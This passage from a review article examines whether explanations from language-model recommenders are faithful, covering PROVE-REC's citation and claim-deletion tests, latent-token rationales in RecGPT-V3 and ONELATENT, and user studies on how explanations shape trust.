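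grounding = (average log-probability of the claim's tokens with the uncited entry hidden) − (the same with the cited entry hidden).

The second test deletes a claim from the proof but keeps the entries that it cites. It measures the change in the margin, which is the score of the product the user really bought next minus the score of its strongest competitor in a random sample:

influence = margin with the claim − margin without the claim.

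A citation or claim passes if the result is above zero. The table compares PROVE-REC with a version that writes proofs in the same form but wasn't trained to pass the tests.

| Data | Citations that pass, without the training | With it | Claims that pass, without the training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon groceries | 52% | 77% | 53% | 82% |
| Amazon tools | 51% | 74% | 53% | 80% |
| Yelp | 51% | 67% | 52% | 73% |

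The results without the training matter more to anyone reading explanations from other systems. That version wrote claims with numbered citations, but hiding the cited entry weakened the claim more than hiding an uncited one in only about half of the cases, as expected by chance. Its citations were therefore no evidence that the model had used the cited entries.

With the training, most citations and claims passed. Rewording the proof's format without changing its meaning had little effect on the margin. For groceries, the shift was 0.019, while deleting a claim lowered the margin by 0.244, so the recommender wasn't just reacting to an unfamiliar prompt. The right product was also in the top ten slightly more often than when the same type of model recommended directly from the full history (6.6% versus 6.1% for groceries).

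The training rewards the model for passing these same tests, so the results show that the training worked, but a different kind of test would be better evidence of faithfulness. The claims also include the citation numbers, so hiding entry 1 might make the model less likely to write "[1]" without making it less likely to write "comfort", and the claim would still pass. Scoring only the words of the preference would rule this out.

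The influence test concerns the product the user bought next, which the system usually doesn't recommend. To test an explanation shown to a shopper, one would have to measure the margin of the product on the screen. Changing "prefer comfort" to "avoid comfort" would also be informative. If the headset kept its lead, the model would be responding to the word "comfort" and ignoring the preference. Hou and colleagues mention such a reversal when they introduce the problem, but their reported test only deletes claims.

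Redundant purchases are a problem here, as they are for leave-one-out. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a correct claim can also fail because it repeats another, and their training encourages the model to use each claim separately.

They also prove an upper bound on the share of failures, but it is too loose to be very useful. The training penalty for a result Δ is ln(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is at least ln 2 for every failure (Δ ≤ 0). The share of failures therefore can't exceed the average penalty divided by ln 2. For citations on Yelp, this bound is 98.6%, while the measured failure rate was 32.6%.

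A claim about a person can pass both tests and still be false. The filters for the training proofs checked their format and citations, but not whether the evidence supported the claim. The results are also very new, and the caption of the main results table still refers to a time "after all experiments are completed".

### Reasons decoded from latent tokens

Writing out reasons takes time, so some companies train recommenders to work without doing so. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (Zheng, Yi and colleagues, July 2026) describes the system behind a recommendation feed on the shopping site Taobao. In an earlier stage of training, the model learned to imitate reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.2 that averaged well over 2,000 tokens per request. The finished model instead uses at most ten latent tokens, which don't correspond to any words. This cut the total time for 1,000 test requests from 1,020 to 295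 seconds.

The report describes these tokens as decodable into a "faithful, human-readable rationale". To make that possible, the developers cut each DeepSeek text into segments, hid some or all of them behind latent tokens, and trained the model to restore the missing text. When every segment is missing, training maximises

ln p(R | x, z, y),

where R is the original reasoning, x is the user's profile and recent clicks, z is the latent tokens and y is the list of recommended product types.

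The profile and clicks (x) and the recommendations (y) may be enough to write a good rationale without the latent tokens (z). In one published example, the profile describes a car owner who likes cute cartoon decorations, and the recommendations include a cartoon ornament and a cartoon sunshade for the car. The decoded rationale is that she likes cartoon decorations and should get car products in that style. Any competent language model could have written this from the profile and the recommendations, which is how SELLER writes its explanations. The latent tokens in these examples look like numbered placeholders. If they are the same for every user, everything in the rationale that is specific to this user must come from the profile, the clicks and the recommendations.

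Zheng and colleagues show examples of decoded rationales but report no score for their faithfulness. Even a rationale that exactly reproduced what DeepSeek wrote might not describe how the recommender reached its answer. The last stage of training gives more reason to doubt that it does. This stage rewards recommendations that the shop's ranking model predicts people will click, subject to limits on quality, variety and length, and nothing in that reward keeps the latent tokens tied to the old reasoning. The share of cases in which the model predicted a category that the user later clicked rose from 34.6% to 36.9% during this stage, so the model's behaviour changed, but the rationales it decodes may not have changed with it.

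The system's summaries of users, such as one describing a K-pop fan, are easier to check because each contains pointers to the purchases and clicks behind it. Human annotators judged 95% of about 21,000 pointers and 83% of about 2,500 labels correct. These results show that the cited behaviour usually fits the summary, but not that the summary influenced a particular recommendation.

Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about a similar system in their October preprint, *ONELATENT*. They add three latent tokens to a recommender for Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and train the model to write a rationale after them. The tokens are the same for every user, so only the activations at those positions can carry information about a particular person. The model can also attend directly to the user's history while writing the rationale, so the researchers do not claim that the latent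 tokens store the whole rationale, however well the model reconstructs it.

A larger model wrote their training rationales, and in two of three variants it was given the user's next action. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, rated one of these two variants highest, with an average of 4.33 out of 5. Knowing the outcome makes it easier to write a persuasive account of what led to it, but the recommender has to predict without it.

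Jiang and colleagues also tested whether recommendations depend on the latent tokens. With all three in place, the code of the right item was among the model's 64 guesses in 19.9% of cases. Removing one token lowered this to 19.4–19.6%, and reordering the three lowered it to 19.5–19.6%. The tokens evidently have a small effect, but since reordering them lowered the rate about as much as removing one, part of the drop may have come from giving the model an unfamiliar input.

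A stronger test would copy the activations at the latent positions from one shopper's run into a second shopper's run, leaving the second shopper's history unchanged. If those activations encode the reason for the recommendation, both the recommendation and the decoded rationale should move towards the first shopper's. If only the recommendation moves, the rationale comes from something other than those activations.

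### How explanations affect the people who read them

Users tend to like explanations that cite evidence. In Sun's study, 50 people each rated 20 recommendations with explanations. They gave CIRR's explanations an average of 4.3 out of 5 for trustworthiness, significantly higher than the alternatives, and particularly liked being able to check the citations. A shopper can check that they bought a crib but not that the crib affected the recommendation, so the ratings measure how plausible the explanations are.

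Trusting a system more is a benefit only when its recommendations are right. A 2026 experiment tested this by showing participants answers from language models that they could not verify. Different groups saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation written after the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. Reasoning and after-the-fact explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Only the arguments for and against made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports Sarkar's suggestion that systems should offer arguments on both sides.

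The task differs from shopping in ways that could matter. An answer in the experiment was either correct or incorrect, whereas a recommendation can be more or less suitable. Shoppers can also check some explanations against what they know about themselves. Someone who isn't expecting a child will immediately see that "because you are expecting a child" is wrong, while the participants had nothing to compare an answer with. The experiment is a better guide to explanations that users can't check, such as a claim that people with similar tastes loved a product, or to cases where someone else reads the inference, such as a manager assessing an employee.

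For the baby monitor, a two-sided explanation could show that the shopper bought a crib and nappies, but that both went to another address. Even without describing the model's reasoning, it could help a shopper or an employee of the shop notice that the purchases were gifts. Testing this would require an experiment with real purchase histories, in which some recommendations rest on a wrong inference and the researchers count how many of those recommendations people reject.
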